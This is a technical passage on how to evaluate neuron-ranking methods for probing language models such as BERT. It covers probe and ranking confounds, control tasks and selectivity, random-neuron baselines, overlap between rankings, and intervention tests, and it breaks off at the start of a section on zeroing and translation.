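Suppose one team ranks BERT's neurons for tense with a linear probe, another team uses a Gaussian probe, and each reports the accuracy of its own probe on its own top 20 neurons. The linear team reports 84% and the Gaussian team 90%, so the Gaussian ranking looks six points better. Then someone runs the two missing combinations (all four figures are hypothetical):

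| | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 84% | 82% |
| Gaussian probe | 88% | 90% |

Each probe does two points better with its own ranking, so neither ranking comes out ahead. The Gaussian probe, however, beats the linear one by four points on the linear ranking and by eight on the Gaussian ranking. When each probe uses its own ranking, the linear probe scores 84% and the Gaussian probe 90%. That six-point gap comes from the classifier, but a reader who saw only those two scores would have credited it to the ranking.

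Write $A(f, R, k)$ for the accuracy of classifier $f$ on the top $k$ neurons of ranking $R$. The usual comparison changes the classifier and the ranking at once, and it splits into two parts:

$$A(f_1,R_1,k) - A(f_2,R_2,k) = \underbrace{A(f_1,R_1,k) - A(f_2,R_1,k)}_{\text{classifier}} + \underbrace{A(f_2,R_1,k) - A(f_2,R_2,k)}_{\text{ranking}}.$$

With the Gaussian classifier as $f_1$ and its ranking as $R_1$, this gives 6 = 8 − 2. Comparing the classifiers on the linear ranking instead gives 6 = 4 + 2. The ranking's share changes from −2 to +2, so comparing rankings under only one classifier isn't enough either.

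### Pairing every ranking with every classifier

Antverg and Belinkov's remedy is to run all the combinations. As a procedure, it looks like this:

1. Produce the rankings, including one that involves no classifier, such as the mean-difference ranking.
2. Add the reverse of each ranking, and a random order.
3. For each k, train every classifier on the first k neurons of every ranking, and record its accuracy on held-out words.
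4. To compare rankings, hold the classifier fixed, and check whether the result survives a change of classifier.
5. To compare classifiers, hold the ranking fixed. The mean-difference ranking is the fairest choice here because neither classifier produced it.
6. Measure how easily each classifier memorizes, using the control tasks described below.

If a classifier still scores well with a ranking that was reversed to make it bad, its accuracy is a poor measure of any ranking's quality.

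The experiments used multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two multilingual models with 768 neurons per layer. The data covered nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and 13 morphological attributes, including tense, case, gender and part of speech. Not every language had data for every attribute, which left 52 language-attribute pairs. Testing each pair on vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 configurations per model.

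In each configuration they compared seven rankings (the probe-weight, greedy Gaussian and mean-difference rankings, their three reversals and a random one) under a linear and a Gaussian classifier, which gives 14 accuracy curves for k up to 150. The data for a gender probe included only words that have a gender, so the probe could not gain accuracy by recognizing words without one. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to judge whether one combination beats another. It checks whether the paired differences across configurations consistently lean to one side.

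### Three accuracy patterns

Antverg and Belinkov left out the reversed rankings and described each configuration by the remaining 1,200 accuracies, from eight combinations at 150 values of k. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the configurations into three groups, a number they chose themselves. The groups differ clearly, but the data don't prove that there are exactly three kinds of behaviour. *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of their paper, gives an example of each group.

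Almost half of the configurations follow the expected pattern, called Standard, in which every ranking does better in its proper order than the random ranking, and the random ranking does better than every reversed one. An example is definiteness in Bulgarian (the difference between "a book" and "the book") at layer 7.

In the G>L pattern, once the number of neurons k passes a certain value, the Gaussian classifier beats the linear classifier even when the Gaussian gets random neurons, or neurons from the bottom of a ranking, and the linear classifier gets the top neurons from its own ranking. This happens, for example, with part of speech in Hindi at layer 12.

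In the L>G pattern, the Gaussian classifier instead levels off early or gets worse as k grows, sometimes falling below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The linear classifier then beats it, even when the linear classifier uses random or bottom neurons and the Gaussian classifier uses the neurons it selected itself. One example is animacy in Russian (whether a noun refers to something living) at layer 2, which also shows this pattern in XLM-R. Most configurations show the same pattern in both models.

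In roughly half of the configurations, the usual comparison could have led a researcher to credit a ranking with an advantage that came from its classifier. The Gaussian classifier also did better overall in the significance tests. With the ranking held fixed, it was significantly better than the linear one on six of the seven rankings at 10 neurons, and on five at both 50 and 150. When each classifier used its own ranking, the Gaussian combination won at 10 and 50 neurons but lost at 150.

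### Where the Gaussian probe fails

In the L>G configurations, few or none of the informative neurons have normally distributed activations, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had noticed. The Gaussian probe therefore models these activations with the wrong distribution, and adding neurons can make it perform worse.

A variant of the tense example from the previous section shows how this happens. Neuron 1 alone again gives either probe an accuracy of 84%. The variant adds three independent neurons. Each averages 1 unit higher on past-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1, except that it takes the value −100 on one present-tense verb in a hundred. These outliers don't hurt the linear probe, because they lie far out on the present-tense side, and its accuracy rises to about 91%.

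The Gaussian probe summarizes each new neuron's present-tense activations with one mean and one standard deviation, which the outliers shift to −1 and 10. An ordinary present-tense activation near 0 then fits the narrow past-tense curve (mean 1, standard deviation 1) about six times better than the wide present-tense one. Each of the three neurons therefore counts as evidence for "past" on most verbs of either tense, and accuracy falls from 84% to about 63%. These outliers are exaggerated, but milder ones cause a weaker form of the same error. A linear probe would have shown that the three neurons are good predictors of tense in this example.

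### Memorization, control tasks and selectivity

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the G>L pattern to memorization. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, detect this shortcut.

In the control task for part-of-speech tagging, each word gets a random label drawn from the 45 tags of the real task, with common tags drawn more often. A probe can only guess the labels of words that never occurred in training. If 95% of the test words occurred in training and guessing is right 10% of the time, a probe that memorized every training word's label scores 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 95.5%.

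Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy. But the large one with a hidden layer can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear probe memorizes a good deal, scoring 71.2% on a task that has no grammar in it. Hewitt and Liang found that smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a suitable weight penalty could raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, mostly didn't, though it was then the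 most popular way to restrain a probe.

Antverg and Belinkov measured selectivity for neuron rankings and found that, once k was large enough, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe with every ranking, in all configurations and both models. One likely reason is that the Gaussian probe has many more parameters. On 150 neurons, it estimates 150 means and 11,325 variances and covariances for each label, while the linear probe learns 150 weights and a constant. The Gaussian probe's prior constrains it somewhat, but it still has much more room to store facts about individual words.

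Memorization helps most for part of speech, where many labels, such as pronouns and determiners, cover a small, fixed set of words. Most of the part-of-speech configurations do fall into the G>L pattern. The explanation does not fit the data perfectly, because Antverg and Belinkov had removed every label with fewer than 100 distinct words. They say this filter removes most function words and makes memorizing harder, so the explanation depends on the function words that remained.

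A control task shows only that a probe can memorize, and the probe may still rely on grammar when grammar is available. Scoring the probe on words absent from its training data would test more directly whether it memorizes. If the Gaussian probe's lead disappeared on those words, memorization would be the cause of the lead.

### What selectivity cannot show

Selectivity describes how a probe behaves on particular activations. It doesn't measure the quality of a ranking, because a selective probe can do well on a badly chosen set of neurons. It also doesn't show whether the model uses the property being probed.

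Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang ran the same linear probe on ELMo's two layers. On the first it reached 97.2% accuracy with a selectivity of 26.0, and on the second 96.6% with a selectivity of 31.4. They suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer because that layer is closer to the words themselves. Low selectivity on a top-k set of neurons can therefore mean that the probe has too much capacity, or that the chosen neurons identify words well.

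In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that activations contribute nothing when the labels are random, so that all of the control accuracy comes from the probe. If that were true, the probe should learn the control task equally well from any representation.

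Another objection is that the control task is a different and in some ways simpler kind of problem than the real one. In real English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best possible model for such a task just memorizes a tag for each word and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. Subtracting the control accuracy from the real accuracy therefore doesn't give the share of the real accuracy that is due to grammar.

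*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs more parameters or more examples therefore scores worse. According to the paper, this removes the need to tune a probe until it is selective.

A control task also guards only against the shortcut it imitates. Giving each word a random label does not test whether a probe relies on the word's position or the style of the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognizing the position. The paper therefore uses two controls. One gives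 every state at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on, with a mean AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that the probe succeeds because the representation encodes the property. That is too strong unless we know which shortcuts the control covers. Ranking neurons for hallucination, for example, would require a control for the question's topic, because some topics are harder than others and neurons that respond to the topic could then predict hallucination.

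### Which ranking is better depends on k

Holding the classifier fixed makes it possible to compare rankings. In Antverg and Belinkov's example of each pattern, the linear classifier did better with the greedy Gaussian ranking when k was small, and better with the linear ranking only when k was larger. If a ranking suited only its own probe, the linear classifier would have done best with the linear ranking at every k. This is good evidence for the Gaussian ranking on small sets, because the linear classifier had no part in producing that ranking.

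Antverg and Belinkov suggest two reasons why the advantage fades. First, greedy selection tries all 768 neurons to choose one, but by the tenth it has tried only 7,635 sets in total, while there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ possible sets of ten. The method is therefore more likely to miss a better set as the set grows. Second, it tends to pass over informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian, and these neurons contain a growing share of the remaining information as k increases.

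The linear ranking is probably weak at small k because the probe learns its weights with all 768 neurons present. A neuron can get a large weight for cancelling noise in several others, but in a set of ten, most of those others are missing and the neuron helps little. As k grows, the set includes more of the neurons that work together.

The mean-difference ranking did decently in these tests but usually came behind the other two, although it does better in tests of whether the model uses the neurons. None of the three is best at every size k, so a claim that one method ranks neurons better than another should specify k.

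### Random neurons as the baseline

Fan and colleagues tested how much the choice of neurons matters. They treated each part-of-speech tag as a yes-or-no concept in BERT, with equal numbers of words inside and outside the concept, so that guessing gets 50%. They trained a linear classifier without a penalty on the top neurons from each method and averaged its accuracy over all tags and layers. In the table, IoU ranks neurons by how well their high activations coincide with the concept.

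| Number of neurons | Probe weights, L2 penalty | Probe weights, L1 penalty | Mean difference | IoU | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% | 93% | 92% | 91% | 81% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% | 94% | 93% | 86% |
| 70 | 98% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

One hundred random neurons reach an accuracy of 92%, but the same accuracy from the top 100 neurons would look like a success in a paper that reported nothing else. The best ranking beats random neurons by 14 points at 30 neurons and by 6 points at 100.

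Fan and colleagues conclude that the classifier can memorize the task. Memorization may be part of the explanation, but the table would look the same if part-of-speech information were spread so widely through the layer that any 100 neurons held a fair amount of it. A control task on the random sets would help distinguish these explanations, though either one undermines a localization claim.

They also conclude that the test favours rankings that come from a similar classifier. The L2 ranking does beat the mean difference by two to three points at every size, but the L1 ranking, which also comes from a linear probe, beats it by only one point at 30 and 50 neurons and ties with it at 70 and 100. The L2 ranking may also lead because probe weights take account of how neurons work together and so find sets that predict better. A linear classifier alone can't distinguish this explanation from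 a bias in the test, and step 4 of the procedure is meant for such cases.

The practical rule is to report the margin over random neurons at small k:

$$m(k) = A(f, R, k) - \text{the average of } A(f, S, k) \text{ over random sets } S \text{ of } k \text{ neurons}.$$

The same classifier appears in both terms, so its general strength largely cancels out. The margin has to be taken at small k because it shrinks as k approaches the full layer. At k = 768, every ranking contains the same neurons, so every margin is zero.

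Reports should give both accuracies along with the margin. Accuracies near 100% leave little room for a gap, so part of the drop from 14 points to 6 in Fan and colleagues' table is a ceiling effect. The random sets make about four times as many errors as the best ranking at both 30 neurons (19% against 5%) and 100 neurons (8% against 2%). Choosing the neurons at k = 100 therefore still helps when building a small classifier, but anyone claiming that the concept sits in those 100 neurons has to explain how random ones reach 92%.

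Reversed rankings can't replace random ones. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked feedforward neurons in three chat models by how far their contribution differs between true and hallucinated answers. They then trained linear probes on as many of the top neurons as the model's activation vector has entries, which is several thousand:

| Neurons (AUROC) | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
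|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Random, mean of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

The top-ranked neurons far outscored the bottom-ranked ones, but in all three models random neurons did slightly better than the top ones. The bottom neurons are an unusually weak baseline. Many of them may hardly vary, and the probe had an L2 penalty with unscaled inputs, which makes small activations hard to use. Derogar Odolou and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and built another control from low-ranked neurons whose activations vary a lot. It scored between 0.568 and 0.600, better than the bottom neurons but still far below random ones. They also note that highly ranked neurons in the later layers may carry overlapping information, which would explain why a more varied random set could match them.

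The ranking did help for small sets of neurons. The top 4 to 256 neurons were compared with 250 random sets, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the top set. Without this matching, the random sets would include many neurons from early layers, where there is little to find, and beating them might show only that the ranking picked the right layers. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the top neurons beat the random average in every model at every size, with the biggest lead at the smallest sizes. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and never in Qwen.

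Random sets also did well in the medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86.

A single random draw isn't enough when k is very small, because individual neurons differ so much. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares one chosen neuron with 20 random ones for each model. In Qwen3-8B, the chosen neuron had an AUROC of 0.665, while neurons drawn at random from the candidate pool averaged 0.728 with a standard deviation of 0.179. The chosen neuron would have looked good next to a single random neuron that scored 0.55 and useless next to one that scored 0.90. That paper ranks neurons by an intervention rather than by probe weights, so the need for a random baseline isn't specific to probing.

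### What a lead over random neurons establishes

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that all three ranking methods generally place informative neurons above uninformative ones, even if none of them gives the best order. Within each classifier, a ranking's proper order was significantly better than a random order, which was significantly better than the reversed order. This held for all three methods, including when the classifier was not used to produce the ranking.

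This is a real defence of probe-weight rankings, because the classifier is the same on both sides and so can't explain the difference. However, it supports only the general direction of the list, not the exact positions. Suppose 200 of a layer's 768 neurons carry tense equally well and the others carry nothing, and a ranking puts those 200 at random places in its top half. Its first ten neurons then include about 5.2 informative ones on average, compared with 2.6 in a random ten and none in the last ten. The ranking passes the test by a clear margin at every small k, even though about half of its top ten neurons carry nothing and the first neuron is no more likely to carry tense than the 300th.

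## How far different methods and data samples agree on the top neurons

Outperforming randomly chosen neurons shows only that a ranking is roughly right. To check which neurons belong at the top, researchers often compare the list with one from another method or another sample of text. This comparison needs a baseline because two lists from the same layer can overlap by chance.

### Overlap by chance

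Suppose two methods each pick 100 of a layer's 768 neurons at random. Each neuron on one list has a 100/768 chance of also being on the other, so the lists share $100^2/768 \approx 13$ neurons on average. The standard deviation is about 3, so 18 shared neurons would not be unusual. Three such lists share about 1.7 neurons on average. In general, $m$ random lists of $k$ neurons out of $N$ share $N(k/N)^m$ neurons on average.

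The Jaccard overlap is the number of neurons two lists share divided by the number in either list. For two random top-100 lists this is 13/187, or 0.07. For random lists of $k$ neurons from a layer of $N$, it is roughly $k/(2N-k)$, which gives 0.03 for the top 50 and 0.33 for half the layer. An overlap figure therefore means little without the list length and the number of neurons in the layer.

Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 neurons of their three rankings with these baselines. In all 156 configurations, the three lists shared at least two neurons, above the baseline of 1.7. Chance can't explain this, because three random lists would share two or more neurons only about half the time. But the agreement could still be small, since two shared neurons out of 100 are enough to exceed the baseline. In most configurations, the mean-difference and probe-weight rankings overlapped the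 most. Antverg and Belinkov find this reasonable because both look for neurons that separate the labels, while the greedy Gaussian ranking selects neurons by performance.

They also compared languages. For grammatical number in layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the mean-difference lists for Spanish and French share 70 of their 100 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.54. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two methods on the same words, because the lists come from entirely different text. The probe-weight lists overlapped less across languages, and the Gaussian lists hardly at all.

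The mean difference may be this consistent because multilingual BERT encodes number in the same neurons for both languages. But the mean difference also favours neurons whose activations vary widely, and those could be the same neurons in any language. Comparing the top neurons for different attributes helps to separate the two explanations. In multilingual BERT, some pairs of attributes share fewer top neurons than expected by chance, so the same neurons can't be at the top of every list. In XLM-R, every pair shares at least as many as expected by chance, and most share more. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that some XLM-R neurons encode several attributes, but a group of neurons whose activations vary unusually widely would produce the same pattern.

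### Letting the methods vote

Nobody has a true list of the neurons for a concept against which to check a ranking. Fan and colleagues therefore scored each method by its agreement with the others, on the hypothesis that neurons found by many methods are more informative. They used two scores, AvgOverlap and NeuronVote. The table works them out for four made-up methods that each pick three neurons:

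| Method | Top three neurons, best first | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | b, a, d | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 3 | b, c, e | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 4 | f, g, a | 0.13 | 0.20 |

AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard overlap between a method's list of top neurons and each of the other methods' lists, ignoring order within the lists. Methods 1 and 2 share neurons a and b, and their lists contain four distinct neurons in total, so their overlap is 2/4. Method 1's overlap is also 2/4 with method 3 and 1/5 with method 4, which gives an average of 0.40.

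NeuronVote takes the order into account. To score method 1, the other three methods vote, giving three points to their top neuron, two to the next and one to the last. Neuron b gets six points, a and f get three each, and no other neuron gets more than two. The consensus list is therefore b, a and f. Method 1 shares two neurons with it out of four in either list, so it scores 0.50. (The formula in the paper sorts the points in ascending order, which would put the least-supported neurons first, but the description makes clear that the best-supported ones should lead.)

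Fan and colleagues scored six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, which all have 768 neurons per layer. The methods were the mean difference, IoU, the greedy Gaussian ranking, and probe weights under L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties. The concepts were 20 part-of-speech tags, 3 semantic tags and 10 chunking tags. They averaged the scores over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

The table gives their averages for part of speech in BERT, over layers 1, 6 and 12. The last column converts AvgOverlap into the approximate number of neurons that two top-50 lists would share.

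| Ranking | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Shared neurons out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 | 21 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | 21 |
| L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 | 19 |
| L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 | 15 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 13 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | 8 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 2 |

The random row matches the chance formula, which gives an average of 0.020 for these three list lengths. Every method scores well above that, so their rankings have something in common. But even the mean difference, which scores highest, shares fewer than half of its top neurons with a typical other method. For the real methods, NeuronVote is about twice AvgOverlap because the consensus list leaves out most neurons that only one method picked.

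BERT has the lowest agreement of the three models. In its best layer, the mean difference reaches an AvgOverlap of 0.47 in RoBERTa and 0.44 in XLM-R. (The detailed table for BERT appears to contain a copying error. Its last-layer values are identical to XLM-R's in five of seven rows, and they don't fit the averages above.)

### What "over 60%" refers to

Fan and colleagues write in the abstract of the same paper that neuron ranking methods "share over 60% of their rankings", which seems to contradict a best average of 0.27. The 60% figure comes from pairwise comparisons in BERT, where the mean-difference and elastic-net lists share 66% of their neurons and the elastic-net and L1 lists share up to 64%. No other pair among the 15 they discuss reaches 60%. The mean difference and L1 share 55%, L2 shares at most 29% with any other method, and IoU and the mean difference share at most 30%.

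These percentages also use a different measure. Fan and colleagues define the pairwise comparison as the intersection of two lists, without dividing by the number of distinct neurons across both. If two top-50 lists share 33 neurons, the overlap is 66% of each list. Together the lists contain 50 + 50 − 33 = 67 different neurons, so their Jaccard overlap is 33/67, or 0.49.

In a separate check, Fan and colleagues let one method vote at a time, which reduces NeuronVote to the Jaccard overlap with that method. The mean difference ranking had an overlap of 0.52 with the elastic net and 0.45 with L1, but only 0.27 with both L2 and IoU, and 0.11 with the Gaussian ranking. An average over all of these is far below the best pair. Three of the six methods agree on roughly half to two thirds of their top neurons, and the rest agree much less.

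Agreement also changes with depth. The table shows NeuronVote for part of speech in layer 6 and in layer 12, the last layer:

| Ranking | BERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.550 → 0.515 | 0.589 → 0.580 | 0.590 → 0.497 |
| Elastic net | 0.544 → 0.391 | 0.495 → 0.380 | 0.531 → 0.373 |
| L1 | 0.545 → 0.395 | 0.453 → 0.350 | 0.471 → 0.267 |
| L2 | 0.405 → 0.360 | 0.491 → 0.510 | 0.446 → 0.455 |

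The two rankings with an L1 term drop sharply in the last layer of every model, while L2 holds steady or rises in RoBERTa and XLM-R. Fan and colleagues suggest that the last layers of those two models contain highly correlated neurons, which L2 handles well. They take the steadiness of the mean difference as further evidence that it is the most reliable method. In BERT, though, the elastic net has a higher NeuronVote than the mean difference in 9 of the 13 layers, counting the embedding layer, so much of the mean difference's lead in that model comes from the last layer.

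L1 tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons, so its list can differ from that of a method that keeps them all, even if both lists contain only informative neurons. A drop in agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that L1 picks worse neurons.

### Is agreement a sign of correctness?

A method's AvgOverlap can rise just because the comparison includes similar methods. In the made-up example, method 4 has the lowest score, 0.13. Adding an exact copy of method 4 raises its score to 0.35, the same as method 1's. Adding two copies gives method 4 the highest score, 0.48 against 0.32 for the next highest, although the copies add no information about the neurons. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they describe as voters forming a "lobby", and recommend including many theoretically different methods.

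Three of their own six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalty. To see how much this similarity matters, they scored the mean difference and the elastic net using each of the 15 combinations of the other four methods as voters. The mean difference scored higher in 12 combinations and the elastic net in the other three, all of which included L1, the method most similar to it. So the mean difference doesn't owe its lead to a group of similar voters, but the size of each score depends heavily on the choice of voters. The elastic net scores 0.516 when L1 is the only voter and 0.096 when the Gaussian ranking is.

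Methods that look different can also share a bias. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares ways of choosing which 30% of units to mask in two chat models. Three simple selectors rank units by weight size, by weight size combined with activation, or by average activation. Their average Jaccard overlap in Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.72 in the attention blocks but 0.44 in the feedforward blocks. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.49 and 0.37. Random choices would overlap at about 0.18. According to the paper, the selectors agree when one obvious statistic, the size of the attention weights, drives all of them, and diverge when it doesn't.

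Activation scale could play the same role in neuron rankings. If activations aren't standardized, both the mean difference and a penalized probe favour neurons that vary widely, so the two methods could agree on those. Fan and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They built a seventh method that divides the mean difference by the neuron's range on the concept's words, and it still overlapped most with the plain mean difference. A bias in the data, such as the earlier mix-up of tense and literary style, would be harder to find because it affects every method.

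The Gaussian ranking is the hardest case for the voting idea because it agrees least with the others, yet it gave the best small sets of neurons for decoding in Antverg and Belinkov's tests, even with a linear classifier. Fan and colleagues link its low score to the finding that the Gaussian method memorizes. However, Antverg and Belinkov attribute memorization to the classifier, not the ranking, so it doesn't explain why the ranking is unusual.

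A more likely reason is that greedy selection skips neurons that repeat information from those already selected, so two lists can differ without either being wrong. Suppose 300 of the 768 neurons carry a concept equally well and two methods each pick 50 of those 300 at random. The lists would share about eight neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.09, which is close to the Gaussian ranking's 0.086. Every neuron on either list would be informative, but neither list would show that the concept resides only in its 50 neurons, because the other 250 carry it equally well.

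When Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons and observed the model's output, the mean-difference ranking generally did best and the Gaussian ranking worst, the same order as in the agreement scores. This supports the voting idea, but only weakly, because two unrelated orderings of three methods would match by chance one time in six.

Low agreement is therefore a serious problem for a claim about where a feature is located, but not for a probe used only to detect it. High agreement is a reason to look more closely at the shared neurons if the methods differ in kind and activation scale can't explain the overlap.

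### Agreement between data samples

Fan and colleagues ran each method on only one sample per concept, so their scores reflect both differences between methods and chance variation in the sample. For plural proper nouns they had 204 examples and an equal number of other words, which leaves about 286 training words for 768 neurons. Four of the 20 part-of-speech tags had fewer training words than there are neurons. If L1 rankings from different samples of this size overlapped by only 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 between the L1 and mean-difference rankings would be about as high as one could expect.

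Bootstrap resampling estimates how much a ranking depends on its sample:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled sentences, with replacement. About 63% of the original sentences appear at least once, some of them several times. Drawing whole sentences is safer than drawing words, because words from one sentence share a context.
2. Rerun the whole procedure on the new sample, including the choice of penalty, and keep the top-k set.
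3. Repeat this many times, for example 100.
4. Compute the Jaccard overlap of every pair of top-k sets and average them. Also count how often each neuron made the top k.

Counting how often each neuron appears in the top lists is often more useful than averaging the overlap between lists. An average overlap of 0.5 could mean that 30 neurons appear in every list while the others keep changing, or that no neuron appears in every list. In the first case, a researcher can still make a claim about the 30. Neurons near the cutoff usually appear in some lists but not others, because their scores are close and a little noise reorders them.

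Agreement between bootstrap samples somewhat overstates agreement between fresh samples, because a neuron that happens to separate the labels in the original sample tends to do so in every resample. Suppose no neuron in a layer carries the concept, and someone ranks 768 independent neurons of equal scale by mean difference. The top-50 lists from two fresh samples would share about three neurons, the chance level, while the lists from two bootstrap samples would share about ten. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows how large this effect is for a given dataset. Splitting the sentences into two halves avoids the effect but leaves smaller samples.

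Cavus and colleagues resampled an L1 probe for hallucination in this way and found its neuron lists only moderately stable. This fits the earlier point that an L1 penalty selects almost arbitrarily among correlated neurons.

### How a ranking settles as the data grows

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, measured how many examples a ranking needs before it stops changing. Their method doesn't train a probe, so the result doesn't carry over directly to probe weights. In each attention or feedforward block, a neuron's activation multiplies a fixed vector of output weights, and the sum of these products over all neurons is the update that the block adds to the model's running representation. RACE scores a neuron by how far its own contribution points in the direction of the whole update:

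$$e_j = a_j\, w_j^\top \hat{d},$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_j$ its output weights and $\hat{d}$ the direction of the update. The scores of all neurons in a block add up to the length of the update. RACE averages them over many tokens (words or pieces of words) and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so a neuron whose average comes from a few unusual tokens ranks lower than one that contributes steadily.

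Wang and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-4B on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python programming problems. They ranked the neurons using 10 problems, then 50, and so on, and compared the top neurons in each layer with the ones from all 378. The table gives the Jaccard overlap, averaged over layers:

| Problems | Feedforward, top 1% | Feedforward, top 10% | Attention, top 1% | Attention, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
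| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Two random lists would have an overlap score of about 0.005 for the top 1% of neurons and 0.05 for the top 10%. With 100 problems, the list of the top 1% of feedforward neurons already shares about 87 of its 97 neurons per layer with the full-data list.

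The design inflates these figures because the subsets are nested and each is compared with the full set that contains it. The ranking from 300 problems, for example, is compared with a ranking from the same 300 problems plus 78 more, and with all 378 the overlap is 1.00 by definition. If the neurons didn't differ at all and the method sorted pure noise, the shared problems alone would make the top-1% lists overlap at about 0.07 for 100 problems and about 0.35 for 300. The reported 0.82 and 0.92 are far higher, so most of the agreement is real. But they don't measure how well two separate sets of 100 problems would agree, and Wang and colleagues used only one random seed. Comparing two non-overlapping halves of 189 problems would have measured agreement between separate samples more directly.

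There are also reasons to expect a probe-weight ranking to stabilize more slowly than RACE's. RACE doesn't fit weights, so correlated neurons don't compete for weight. It also scores every token the model generates, which gives it far more data than the number of problems suggests. The 378 problems produced 98,560 tokens, about 260 each, so 10 problems provide about 2,600 observations. Changing the parameters of RACE's uncertainty margin over wide ranges left the top 1% of neurons almost the same, with a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.98, whereas changing a probe's penalty can reorder the list.

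A stable ranking can still be useless. Sorting neurons by index number, for example, gives the same top 50 for every sample. The RACE results have a milder form of this problem, because the attention lists settle faster than the feedforward lists but are less specific to programming. Wang and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons separately for programming, mathematics and general text. Of the attention neurons on at least one list, 26% were on all three, compared with 8.5% of the feedforward neurons. Some of the attention neurons are stable across programming problems because they rank high on almost any text.

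## Testing whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons

Antverg and Belinkov's Pitfall II is judging a ranking only by the information its neurons encode, which the model may not use. They test whether the model uses it by changing the top-ranked neurons while the model runs. This test doesn't use a probe, so a strong classifier can't make up for a poor ranking.

### The procedure

Antverg and Belinkov proceeded as follows:

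1. Choose a property, a layer and a ranking, such as the mean-difference ranking for gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT.
2. Run a sentence through the model up to that layer and take the activation vector $h$ of every word that has the property.
3. Change the activations of the top k neurons and leave the other 768 − k alone. Call the new vector $h'$.
4. Run the remaining layers on the new vectors and note which word the model now predicts at each position.
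5. Check whether the word has changed, and whether the intended property is the only thing about it that has changed.
6. Repeat for increasing k and for every ranking, including a random one and the reversed versions.

Let $D(h)$ be the word that the remaining layers predict from $h$. If $D(h')$ differs from $D(h)$, those layers use something in the changed neurons, but it could be anything. An intervention on tense that turns "sleeps" into "and" has hit something the model uses without showing that it is tense. Two further conditions deal with this. With $L$ for a word's lemma (its dictionary form) and $A$ for its value of the property, they are

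$$L(D(h')) = L(D(h)) \quad\text{and}\quad A(D(h')) \neq A(D(h)).$$

A change from "sleeps" to "slept" meets both, because the verb is the same and the tense is different.

Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words from the model, so it receives "sleeps" as input and would normally return "sleeps". The test therefore shows which neurons the later layers use to reproduce a word in its correct form. Testing whether those layers also use the verb's tense to predict other words in the sentence would require a different method, such as hiding a word that depends on the tense.

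### Zeroing and translation

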